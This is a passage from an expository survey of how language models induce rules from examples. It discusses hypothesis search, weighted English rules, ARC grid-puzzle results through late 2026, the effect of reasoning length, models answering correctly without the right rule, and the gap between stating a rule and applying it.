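A model has to be fairly likely to propose a rule in order to find it, and the two failures at the bottom of the table show that being short doesn't guarantee this. Adding 47 before testing for primes makes the program only a few characters longer, but it lowered GPT-5's score by almost 20 points, presumably because nobody expects such a rule. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function designed to make its output look random. A short program can compute it, but the examples don't help to identify that program, and no method in the study scored above 54% on it.

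Singhal and colleagues also tested LLM-PV on five ordinary datasets, such as predicting a person's income bracket from census answers, after disguising the numbers so that the model couldn't recognise the data. LLM-PV came first on one and was within about two points of the best method on the other four. These datasets probably have no short exact rule, so writing a program is only one of several reasonable methods for them.

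### Where hypothesis search fails

If a search fails, either the model never had the right idea or it lost the idea later. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, separated these possibilities for GPT-4o on 100 list puzzles that people had also attempted. Their search had three stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote 64 rules in English.
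2. It condensed them into eight.
3. It wrote eight Python programs for each of the eight rules, and revised a failing program up to three times using the error messages.

Each puzzle had 11 trials, and before each trial the model saw all the earlier examples. The search got 48.7% of the test items right, close to people's 52.1%. When GPT-4o wrote a program directly from the examples, without an English rule, it got 35.9%.

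Parab and colleagues conclude that English rules help guide the search for a program. That may be true, but their comparison doesn't establish it. The search could call the model more than 250 times per trial, while direct generation produced a single program with no chance to revise it. Sampling 250 programs directly and testing them all would have been a fairer comparison.

The analysis of the stages is more useful. A language model compared the English rules with the true ones:

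- At least one of the 64 rules was correct in 46.4% of trials.
- After condensing, a correct rule remained in only 34.5%. The second stage therefore threw away about a quarter of the successes of the first.
- When a correct rule survived to the third stage, the resulting program passed the test item in 95.9% of trials.

Coming up with the right idea was clearly the main difficulty. However, the 46.4% makes GPT-4o look worse at this than it was, because one trial in eleven came before any examples and the next few trials came after very few examples, when nobody could reliably state the rule.

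After revision, only 4.3% of the wrong rules led to a program that reproduced all the examples. Parab and colleagues infer that revision mostly corrects faulty code rather than wrong rules. This agrees with the experiments on mislabelled examples, where most of the gain came from picking the best of several initial rules and revising them added a little.

The search also passed many tests without finding the right rule. In 37.0% of the trials where neither English stage had produced a correct rule, a program still got the test item right. The grading model judged that 45.4% of all passing programs had the wrong rule. This is unsurprising with only one test item per trial, but it means that "close to human performance" describes the answers and not necessarily the rules.

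### Many weighted rules instead of one

All these methods search for one rule, but some data have no single rule worth finding. Judging whether a hotel review is fake, or predicting which of two tweets more people will share, depends on many clues that each shift the odds a little and sometimes conflict.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, a different group from the Yang and colleagues who proposed inducing rules in English, combined a language model with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Their procedure is as follows:

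1. The model reads a random sample of labelled texts and writes five rules in English.
2. The model applies each rule to every training text and records a vote: +1 for one label, −1 for the other, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. Rules that apply to less than 20% of the texts are dropped.
3. Logistic regression gives each rule a weight. A penalty on large weights pushes useless rules to exactly zero.
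4. The 20 texts with the largest prediction errors go back to the model along with the current rules, and it writes new or revised ones. If there are more than ten, the method keeps the ten that do best on separate validation texts. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the validation score stops improving.

With votes z₁, z₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the predicted probability of the first label is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

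and b is a constant. Suppose, with invented weights, that "reviews without concrete details are fake" has weight 1.0 and "reviews that mention a drawback are genuine" has weight 0.4. If a vague review mentions a drawback and b is 0, then t = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the review is fake with probability 65%. Neither rule has to be true without exception.

The next table compares the percentage of correct answers from this method and others on six datasets. All the methods use DeepSeek-V3.2. "One refined rule" is the method of Qiu and colleagues.

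| Dataset | Direct, no examples | Direct, a few examples | One refined rule | RLIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 53.9 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| Signs of stress in posts | 64.7 | 63.8 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| More popular headline | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| Text written by AI | 82.4 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| More shared tweet | 63.5 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 65.7 |

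RLIE beat the single rule on all six, by 4 to 10 points. On citations and tweets, though, it beat a model given neither rules nor examples by only about two points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. RLIE tested its rules on the whole validation set, while the single-rule method used only ten examples and so was much more likely to choose a bad rule. In the final set for headlines, one rule also had most of the weight. The rule about surprising outcomes had a weight of 0.039, the one about relatable scenarios had 0.005, and the one about urgency had 0. Leaving the constant b aside, the second rule could affect a prediction only when the first abstained. For this dataset, most of the improvement may have come from finding one good rule.

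The arithmetic, at least, is better done outside the model. When DeepSeek-V3.2 made the decision itself from the ten or fewer rules in its prompt, it did worse than the formula on all six datasets. Adding the weights to the prompt lowered its accuracy further on five of them. Even when the prompt also included the formula's prediction, the model did worse than the formula on five datasets, because it sometimes replaced that prediction with a worse one.

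Weighting doesn't help when the label depends on an exact combination. In the parity task with ten hidden positions, no single bit helps predict the label, so no set of weights on separate bits would beat guessing. A single rule that states the whole combination solves the task without weighting. Whether to look for one rule or many therefore depends on the data. A person often knows which to look for beforehand, because they know that someone made up the rule for list puzzles, for example, and that no one made up a rule for which tweets get shared.

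### Grid puzzles: writing a program or drawing the answer

The most widely followed test of rule induction is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of coloured input and output grids, plus one more input grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and use it to produce the missing output. A grid can have up to 30 cells per side and ten colours. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. Other puzzles involve symmetry, counting or objects that fall until they hit something.

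People find these puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

A computer can solve an ARC puzzle by writing a program that turns the example inputs into the outputs and running it on the new grid, or by predicting the new grid directly. Papers on ARC call the first method "induction" and the second "transduction". Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* by training one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to write Python programs and another to predict grids. Both copies trained on the same 100,000 artificial puzzles, which language models had made by varying and recombining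 100 handwritten ones.

With two attempts at each of 400 validation puzzles, the program writer solved 18.8% and the grid predictor 15.3%. The two models solved mostly different puzzles. This wasn't chance, because each kind of model solved the same kinds of puzzles when Li and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points. The program writer did better on exact calculations and on puzzles that combine several ideas. The grid predictor did better on puzzles about vaguer visual impressions, which fits the MiniARC results.

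The two approaches are also easy to combine, because only a program can be checked against the examples. The combined system sampled up to 2,048 programs and used one that reproduced all the examples. If none did, it used the predicted grid. It solved 26.5% of the tasks.

About 9% of the programs that reproduced every example still gave the wrong test grid. A majority vote among the fitting programs would have corrected around half of these errors. Parab and colleagues found a much higher rate of false success, but their model started with very few examples, and they compared the rules themselves with the true ones. A test grid with hundreds of cells is also much harder to get right by luck than a short list.

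People's mistakes on ARC seem to have a different cause. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represented people's answers as programs. Many of the programs reproduced only some of the examples the person had seen, perhaps because people check their idea against one or two pairs and stop. Programs that fitted all the examples but gave a different answer made up only 1.7% of the attempts.

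*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only one of the two approaches scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, and that all the top scores came from combining them. In 2025, each approach did a little better alone. SOAR, which repeatedly trains a language model on its own attempts to write programs, reached 52%, and the Tiny Recursive Model, which predicts grids with only 7 million parameters, reached about 45%. Both received ARC Prize awards that year.

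The results from late 2026 are in another league. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, in percent:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
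| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Smaller systems have improved too. ARC Prize also runs a competition for programs that work offline on a limited computing budget. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The entry won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

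ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are thus close to solved. But the scores only measure how many grids are correct, not how often a model had a correct rule or whether it had stated one at all.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what the goal is. Part of the large improvement between July and November came from how the test was run, which bears on whether longer reasoning helps a model.

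### Whether longer reasoning helps

The main evidence that reasoning at length can hurt rule induction comes from *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, which compared four models that reason at length with four that don't. Each model read records of chess, poker, dice or blackjack games with altered rules and had to state the rules. In chess, each of eight kinds of piece followed either an ordinary rule or a special one, such as "any number of squares in a straight line, then one square diagonally". Each of the 225 chess records showed every kind of piece moving at least three times. GPT-4o graded every stated rule three times, and the majority grade counted.

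Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On the first special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The reasoning models also scored lower than the other two in the other three games.

The researchers then read the reasoning behind the failures. In most cases the model had looked at the right things but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things such as card suits or chess pieces. It accounted for 40–61% of failures, depending on the game and model.

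The comparison doesn't support much of a conclusion about reasoning in general, partly because the models aren't matched pairs. The DeepSeek-R1 tested was a 32-billion-parameter version, while DeepSeek-V3 is about twenty times larger, and Grok-3-mini was compared with the full Grok-2. The comparison between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o is the closest to fair, but GPT-4o was also the judge. In addition, three moves of a piece will often fit several special rules, so a wrong answer may be as reasonable as the right one.

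The arithmetic mistakes are also more understandable than they sound, because many of the special rules are arithmetical. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, lists all the rules. In blackjack, for example, a hand wins if its total is a prime number, and in poker, five consecutive primes beat three of a kind. Looking for arithmetic in card values was therefore a reasonable way to find some of the rules, though not all of them.

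The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. It treats reasoning as a series of steps that each move the model's belief towards or away from the truth. If eₖ is the error after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γα) eₖ₋₁ − γε

where γ is how far the model moves at each step, α is how relevant the step was (negative if it was misleading) and ε is random noise. Jin and colleagues argue that the expected squared error first falls and then rises as steps are added, so that there is an ideal length. But this doesn't follow from the formula alone. If later steps are as good as earlier ones on average, the expected squared error moves in one direction, either down to a level set by the noise or steadily up. It can only turn upwards if the later steps are different, for example because the model runs out of useful questions. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

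The researchers then gave the reasoning models a template (identify the relevant objects, propose rules, check them), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. This raised accuracy by 20–40% on several special rules in chess and dice, and in most games the reasoning models then did better than the non-reasoning models had. This suggests that the problem was how the models reasoned, rather than reasoning itself. The template's steps are roughly those of iterative refinement, with the model doing the checking.

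Most other comparisons favour reasoning models when the rule is complicated. On *InductionBench*, o3-mini found far more of the string-rewriting rules than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did much better than GPT-4o on the hardest train puzzles. One exception comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that answering directly beat step-by-step reasoning on short pattern puzzles. Apart from Zheng's experiments, these comparisons are between different models, which differ in more than how long they reason.

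A cleaner test varies the reasoning effort of one model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does this in two conditions. In the first, the model could carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. In the second, the system also kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed it when it got too long.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
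| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model kept only its notes, more reasoning helped a great deal, although a little reasoning was worse than none. When it also kept its earlier reasoning, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in the previous model, GPT-5.6, and attributes a threefold improvement in its score to keeping and compressing its reasoning. This also explains part of the jump in the table of ARC scores. Reasoning for longer at each move is an inefficient way to make up for discarded reasoning, because the model has to work out again why it rejected a rule.

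These results don't show how GPT-6 would do on the altered chess and card games, where the model had all the evidence from the start. But they show no sign of the harm found in 2025 for a model that gathers evidence as it goes, apart from the unusual dip at low effort.

The notes and programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote during the games closely resemble the methods in this section. It recorded each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and wrote a separate script to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

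## Correct answers without the correct rule

Scores on grid puzzles don't show whether a model found the rule or used something else that happened to work. Several studies have therefore tested the same models on both answering new cases and stating the rule. The models are usually better at answering than at stating the rule, and it is hard to work out why.

### Short lists with a hidden rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, made this comparison with lists of digits. Each rule adds some positions together, copies one position to another, multiplies a position by a constant and adds another constant, fills positions with a fixed digit, or swaps them. One rule is

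[A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C]

which turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. In the main test, the model saw five labelled examples. One question asked it to state the rule, and a separate question, with the same examples, asked for the output of a new list. The researchers also presented the rules as everyday situations such as trades of goods, as Python functions, and as strings of letters. These are the results for plain lists, in percent:

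| Model | 3 numbers: rule / answer | 5 numbers: rule / answer | 8 numbers: rule / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 / 68 | 58 / 63 | 46 / 42 |
| GPT-4o | 41 / 68 | 35 / 58 | 33 / 42 |
| Claude 3.5 | 44 / 79 | 22 / 65 | 24 / 46 |

For lists of five numbers, Claude 3.5 gave the right answer about three times as often as it stated the right rule. But GPT-4 did slightly better at stating the rule than at giving the answer for lists of eight numbers, perhaps because all eight numbers in the answer have to be right.

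Li and colleagues tested whether answers are easier to guess than rules. They changed one of three examples so that it broke the rule, which wouldn't affect the accuracy of guesses that ignore the examples. GPT-4o's score fell by about three quarters on both tasks, from 50% to 13% for rules and from 66% to 15% for answers. Claude 3.5's fell by 81% for rules and 66% for answers. The answers therefore depended on the examples, which rules out blind guessing. Answering a query may still be easier than stating the rule, since a model could need less from the examples to do it.

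Li and colleagues also gave the models increasing numbers of examples and recorded when each model first gave the right answer and when it first stated the right rule. The answer usually came first. They argue that a model that relied on a rule would find the rule no later than the answer, but a model can rely on a wrong rule and still answer a particular query correctly. In the HELP and HURT tasks, the examples determined the answer to most test items before they determined the rule, so even a perfect reasoner would often get the answer first.

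### Help from nearby examples

Suppose one of the examples is [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] and the query is [3, 4, 7]. The two inputs differ only in the middle number, by 1. A model might notice that the first two output numbers equal the middle input number plus 7, and correctly answer [11, 11, 7]. This pattern works for any list that ends in 7, but for [3, 4, 2] it would give [11, 11, 2], while the true rule gives [6, 6, 2]. The model therefore needs little more than the nearby example to answer the query correctly, even if it hasn't found the true rule.

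Li and colleagues measured the distance between two inputs as the largest difference at any position:

d(x, x′) = max over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ|

The distance here is 1. They then controlled how close the examples were to the query. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o on lists of five numbers:

| Examples in the prompt | 3 examples | 5 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
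| Chosen at random | 52 | 66 | 76 |
| Every position within 1 of the query | 78 | 84 | 86 |
| Some positions within 1, but not all | 48 | 69 | 75 |
| No position within 1 | 46 | 49 | 61 |

Three examples close to the query helped more than eight random ones. This would be surprising if the model first worked out the general rule, because examples that are all alike give less information about it. But GPT-4o still got about half the answers right from five examples that were far from the query, so it can't have relied on nearby examples alone.

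When GPT-4o answered a query correctly, Li and colleagues also tested it on other inputs. With examples close to the query, it could get over 90% right within a distance of 1 from the query, but in some settings its accuracy over the full range of inputs was only about 50%. This looks more like using a rule that holds locally, such as "the middle number plus 7", than like copying. Any learner that is unsure of the rule will be more reliable near its examples, since the rules that fit them tend to agree there.

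In some other tests, plain copying is a more likely explanation. In one type of task in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, success was highest at a moderate number of demonstrations and then declined, even though further demonstrations revealed more of the rule. Success was higher when the prompt made copying easier. A small set of demonstrations might contain the item the model needed, with few others to choose from.

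### Rules with too many conditions

In MIRAGE, five examples may fit several rules, so a model could lose marks for a rule as reasonable as the intended one. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their HELP and HURT study by giving the models 100 or 200 examples and checking every rival rule by computer. With 100 examples, every wrong rule contradicted at least one example in the prompt in 47 of 48 cases. With 200, this was true in all 48.

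They tested four open models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Half the test items were HELP and half were HURT, so guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover the four models:

| Form of the true rule | Direct prediction | Prediction from the stated rule | Attributes named, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions required | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 |
| Any one condition enough | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 |
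| At least m conditions required | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 |

The inputs had only seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered, so the models named nearly all of them. No model ever named exactly the right set. When they named a relevant attribute, they often allowed too many levels for it, which Liu and colleagues call over-specification.

Listing extra attributes does the most harm when meeting any one condition is enough. Suppose a model lists seven attributes and allows two of the three levels for each. A random input fails all seven conditions once in 3⁷ = 2,187 cases, so the rule almost always outputs HELP and gets half the test right. If an input must meet every condition, an extra attribute does no harm as long as the rule allows all of its levels.

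Some of the models' direct answers would have been better than their rules by chance, so Liu and colleagues also compared the two on the same queries. The stated rule gave the wrong answer on 32–39% of the queries that the model had answered correctly without it. The reverse happened much less often. On a real dataset about whether mushrooms are edible, Qwen predicted 96% correctly from the examples but only 67% from its own rule.

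The researchers then gave away parts of the true rule, to find out which part the models were missing. The table shows rule recovery, in percent, again as a range over the four models:

| Revealed in the prompt | All conditions required | Any one enough | At least m required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–6 | 0 | 0 |
| How many attributes matter | 0–9 | 0 | 0 |
| Which attributes matter | 19–84 | 0 | 0 |
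| The allowed levels, without the attributes | 0–6 | 0–9 | 0 |
| Both attributes and levels | 97–100 | 81–100 | 0–100 |
| Attributes, levels and m | – | – | 81–100 |

Once the prompt lists the attributes and their levels, it contains the whole rule for the first two forms, and the model only has to copy it out. The high scores near the bottom of the table are therefore less informative than the row for attributes alone. For rules that require all conditions, choosing the attributes was clearly the main obstacle, since three of the four models could work out most of the levels once they were given the attributes. For the other forms, the models couldn't find the levels even with the attributes given.

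In another test, the prompt gave the right attributes but added one wrong level to each attribute's list. The examples contradicted the added level, so a model that checked the list against them would have removed it. Recovery fell to 31–97% when all conditions were required, to 0–38% when one was enough, and to 0–16% when m were required. Qwen scored the 97%, so it could correct the hint for the simplest form of rule. Some of the decline may have occurred because models treated the hint as an instruction and did not check it.

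Asking the models to reason step by step, or to criticise and revise their rules, didn't reliably help. With no hints, step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen's rules from 63% to 54% when all conditions were required. But none of the four models was trained to reason at length, so these results are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

### Training a model to state the rule and use it

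These failures don't mean that a language model can't learn the rules. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 rules of the "at least m" form and tested it on rules with new combinations of attributes. They trained one version only to write the rule, and another to also answer two queries for each rule, one HELP and one HURT.

| Training | "At least m": direct prediction / rule recovery | "All required": direct / recovery | "Any one enough": direct / recovery |
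|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 66 / 0 |
| Writing rules only | 50 / 96 | 50 / 95 | 51 / 96 |
| Writing rules and answering | 98 / 97 | 97 / 94 | 99 / 98 |

Both versions could state almost any rule of the three forms, although they had trained on only one form. But the model in the middle row, which could write down the rule 96% of the time, did no better than guessing when it had to answer HELP or HURT directly. Perhaps training on one kind of output had damaged its ability to produce the other. Either way, being able to state the rule wasn't enough to predict with it, and the untrained models could predict without being able to state the rule.

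Training on both tasks also raised direct prediction accuracy from 64% to 98%. No version was trained only to answer queries, so practice at answering, rather than learning to state rules, may account for all of the improvement. The skill is also narrow, since every rule used the same kind of attributes, the same three levels and one of three known forms.

### Visual puzzles and lucky guesses

Wang and colleagues checked whether correct answers to the visual puzzles in MMIQ came with the correct rule. They wrote down the true rule for 200 puzzles and asked the models being tested to show their reasoning. Three smaller models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then voted on whether the reasoning contained that rule. Two people each reviewed 150 of the judgements. Their agreement with the vote had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement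 expected by chance.

The next table shows the results with one other solved puzzle in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct rule | Correct answer, wrong rule | Accuracy when the rule was right | Accuracy when the rule was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5% | 40.3% | 19.6% | 97% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.9% | 27.6% | 20.7% | 87% | 29% |
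| GPT-5.4 | 43.1% | 24.9% | 19.7% | 94% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.5% | 20.2% | 16.6% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.2% | 2.7% | 22.6% | 96% | 23% |

Almost half of GPT-5.4's correct answers came from a wrong rule, as did a third of Gemini's and nine tenths of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Wang and colleagues call these answers lucky guesses, and the last column supports this. MMIQ's questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Most models were right about that often when their rule was wrong, and only Gemini did noticeably better.

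This experiment therefore differs from MIRAGE, where the models had some way of reaching good answers without the rule. Here, success depended almost entirely on finding it. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning from labelled examples, because each puzzle has its own rule and GPT-5.4 found the right one 23.1% of the time even with no other puzzle in the prompt.

The paper's training method, MMInduction, teaches a model to examine each solved puzzle, extract a rule and apply it to the new one. Training starts with reasoning written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering correctly, recognising unhelpful puzzles and citing helpful ones. The method also removes repetitive parts of the images and spreads the model's attention more evenly over them. With three solved puzzles in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of correct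 rules rose from 3.2% to 20.8%, and its rate of correct answers from 27.5% to 38.5%. The trained model must therefore still have answered at least 17% of the puzzles correctly with a wrong rule.

### Whether a model can explain its own classifications

A model could also be following a simple rule without being able to report it. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested this with rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The prompt had 64 examples, each a string of five words or numbers labelled True or False. The researchers found that a person could work out even the hardest rule from 16 examples.

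They wanted to be sure that a model was following the intended rule before asking about it. So they also tested it on inputs altered to expose near misses, such as "parisian" in place of "paris", or a word with two letters swapped. They then asked for the rule in two ways, as a choice between two statements and in the model's own words. The table gives the averages for the three rules that each model classified best:

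| Model | Ordinary inputs | Altered inputs | Choosing the rule from two | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

An explanation that differed from the intended rule still counted as correct if it described how the model classified inputs. Even so, GPT-3 almost never gave a correct explanation. It also did no better than chance at choosing between two statements when only one fitted the examples, so its difficulty wasn't just in putting the rule into words.

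Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly on ten rules, but it couldn't state any of those rules. After further training on correct explanations of the other rules, it still scored 0% at stating seven of the ten, and above 15% on only one. Training helped more when the model had to choose between two statements, and it ended up above chance on nine of the ten rules.

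The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that much of the gap in older studies comes from weak models, although GPT-4 still had trouble with some very simple rules. Stating a rule correctly also doesn't prove much about how a model works, because GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from the examples when asked, without having used it to classify. Sherburn and colleagues suggest looking inside the model as one way to check whether it used the rule it states.

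### What happens inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, the models had to infer from labelled examples which label went with which class. The examples were either film reviews, classed as positive or negative, or questions, classed into six types. The researchers compared prompts that were identical except that the labels were swapped.

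The models followed whichever label assignment the examples showed in 79–85% of cases for reviews and 66–73% for questions. When the researchers scrambled the pairing of inputs and labels, these rates fell to 42–54% for reviews and 17–26% for questions. So the models had learned how inputs related to labels, not just which labels were possible.

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier words to later ones. Chen and colleagues took the information that attention carried from the examples in one prompt and inserted it while the model processed a second prompt, whose examples had different labels. This reproduced 96–100% of the effect of changing the labels. Information from the label words alone reproduced 91–99%, while information from the inputs reproduced only 2–11%. Weakening the information from the examples also lowered accuracy, significantly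 in five of the six combinations of model and task.

According to Chen and colleagues, the model forms the rule from relations across the examples, and the rule then affects the answer through the positions of the labels. That is plausible, but a model with no general rule could produce the same pattern by copying the label of the most similar example, since it would also get nearly all the information it needed from the label words. The experiment shows that the examples cause the answer and where their influence comes from, but not whether the model copies from similar examples or applies one rule to all inputs. The rules were also very simple, since the models could already recognise a positive review and only had to learn its label.

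The examples sometimes influenced the model, but too weakly to decide the answer. When Chen and colleagues amplified the contribution of the examples sixteenfold in cases the model had answered wrongly, 22.5% of the answers became correct, compared with none when they added a random signal of the same strength. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the examples.

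### Is stating a rule simply harder?

These models may find the rule but be worse at the extra task of writing it down. Loo and colleagues point out that the same can be true of people.

Some of the evidence indicates that a model can infer more about a rule than it first states. When Li and colleagues first showed GPT-4o five solved problems of the same kind, its score for stating the rule on plain lists rose from 46% to 63%, while its score for answers stayed at 76%. For rules in the form of Python functions, the gap disappeared, with 55% for rules and 54% for answers. The quick success of Liu and colleagues' training and GPT-4's perfect score when it only had to choose the rule from two statements also support this.

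Scoring also affects the results, because a rule with one wrong condition counts as a complete failure even though it may predict well. But this doesn't explain why rules were far less accurate than direct answers when Liu and colleagues tested both on the same queries, since a nearly correct rule would have done well on that test. Difficulty in applying rules doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the models did much better when given the true rule.

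The objection also doesn't explain why GPT-4o was much more accurate when the examples were close to the query than when they were further away. If it had the full rule and merely couldn't express it, distance wouldn't matter much. Most likely, models often have something between a list of examples and the true rule, which works for many queries but not for all inputs. When asked for the rule, they have to turn this into a general statement, and they add conditions that the examples don't support.

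There is less evidence about stronger models. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) asked frontier reasoning models to describe the structure behind a random walk, a sequence in which each item must be a neighbour of the previous one on a hidden map. The models rarely described it completely. The task requires both finding the structure and describing it, so they could have failed at either.

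A test can avoid the problem of wording by using queries on which the true rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers. For the list rule, [3, 4, 2] separates "the middle number plus the last" from "the middle number plus 7", and the model only has to give a number. Sherburn and colleagues' altered inputs work the same way. GPT-4 scored 100% on ordinary inputs and 93% on the altered ones, but the 93% is better evidence that it was following something close to the intended rules, even where it couldn't state them.

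## Correct rules that are not applied correctly

The executor can misapply a rule even when the rule is correct. In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models additions in an unstated number base, such as 76 + 76 → 174. The rule here is to add in base 8, so 36 + 33 should give 71. If a model answers 70, the answer alone doesn't show whether it wrongly inferred base 9, where 70 is the correct sum, or inferred base 8 and made an addition error.

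Two kinds of experiment can distinguish errors in a model's rule from errors in applying it. In the first, a program applies the model's stated rule, so any remaining errors come from the rule. This requires the rule to be in a form the program can run. In the second, the model is given the true rule to apply, so any remaining errors come from applying it. However, a researcher's wording of the true rule may be easier to follow than the model's own.

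### GPT-4 in place of the program

Qiu and colleagues ran the first experiment in reverse. In their refinement method, a program applied the rules that GPT-4 had written. They then gave the same finished rules to GPT-4 and asked it to apply them to the same new inputs. The figures are percentages:

| Puzzles | Items right: program / GPT-4 | Tasks right: program / GPT-4 | Items right by direct prediction |
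|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSCAN | 93.3 / 67.6 | 85.0 / 0.0 | 61.7 |
| List Functions | 71.2 / 65.8 | 61.2 / 50.0 | 65.1 |
| ACRE | 82.5 / 77.8 | 59.0 / 47.0 | 64.0 |
| MiniARC | 18.7 / 10.8 | 14.6 / 5.4 | 33.1 |

The rules are identical in each pair, so the whole difference comes from the executor. On MiniSCAN, task accuracy fell from 85% to zero when GPT-4 applied its own rules instead of leaving them to a parser. Task accuracy exaggerates the drop because each task has ten test items, so an executor that gets 67.6% of items right, with independent mistakes, would complete only about 2% of tasks. Still, GPT-4 lost a quarter of the items by applying the rules itself.

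The last column shows that GPT-4 did no better on List Functions when it applied its own rule than when it answered directly from the examples. On MiniSCAN, it gained only six points by applying its rules, even though they were nearly always sufficient.

Asking GPT-4 to think step by step didn't help. On ACRE it lowered task accuracy from 47% to 25%. Taking a majority vote over five answers made little difference on any of the puzzles. Weaker models of the time also had trouble applying their own rules. On MiniSCAN, Claude 2's rules gave the right answer for 41.2% of items when the parser applied them and 4.0% when Claude 2 did.

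Qiu and colleagues find the size of the gap puzzling, since people who have worked out a rule can usually use it, though they don't claim that a language model should match an interpreter. The gap may be partly due to the rules being made for the interpreter. MiniSCAN rules are grammar rules with numbered priorities, and a long command requires applying several of them inside one another, which is what parsers are designed to do. The method also kept whichever rules worked best when the interpreter ran them, so it never selected for rules that GPT-4 could follow.

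### A program in place of the model

Cheng and colleagues separated the two steps more systematically. They used addition in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, sentences with a changed word order, maps with changed compass directions, and ciphers. In one condition, the model received the true rule without examples and had to apply it. In another, called SolverLearner, the model received eight examples and wrote a Python function, which an interpreter applied to the test cases.

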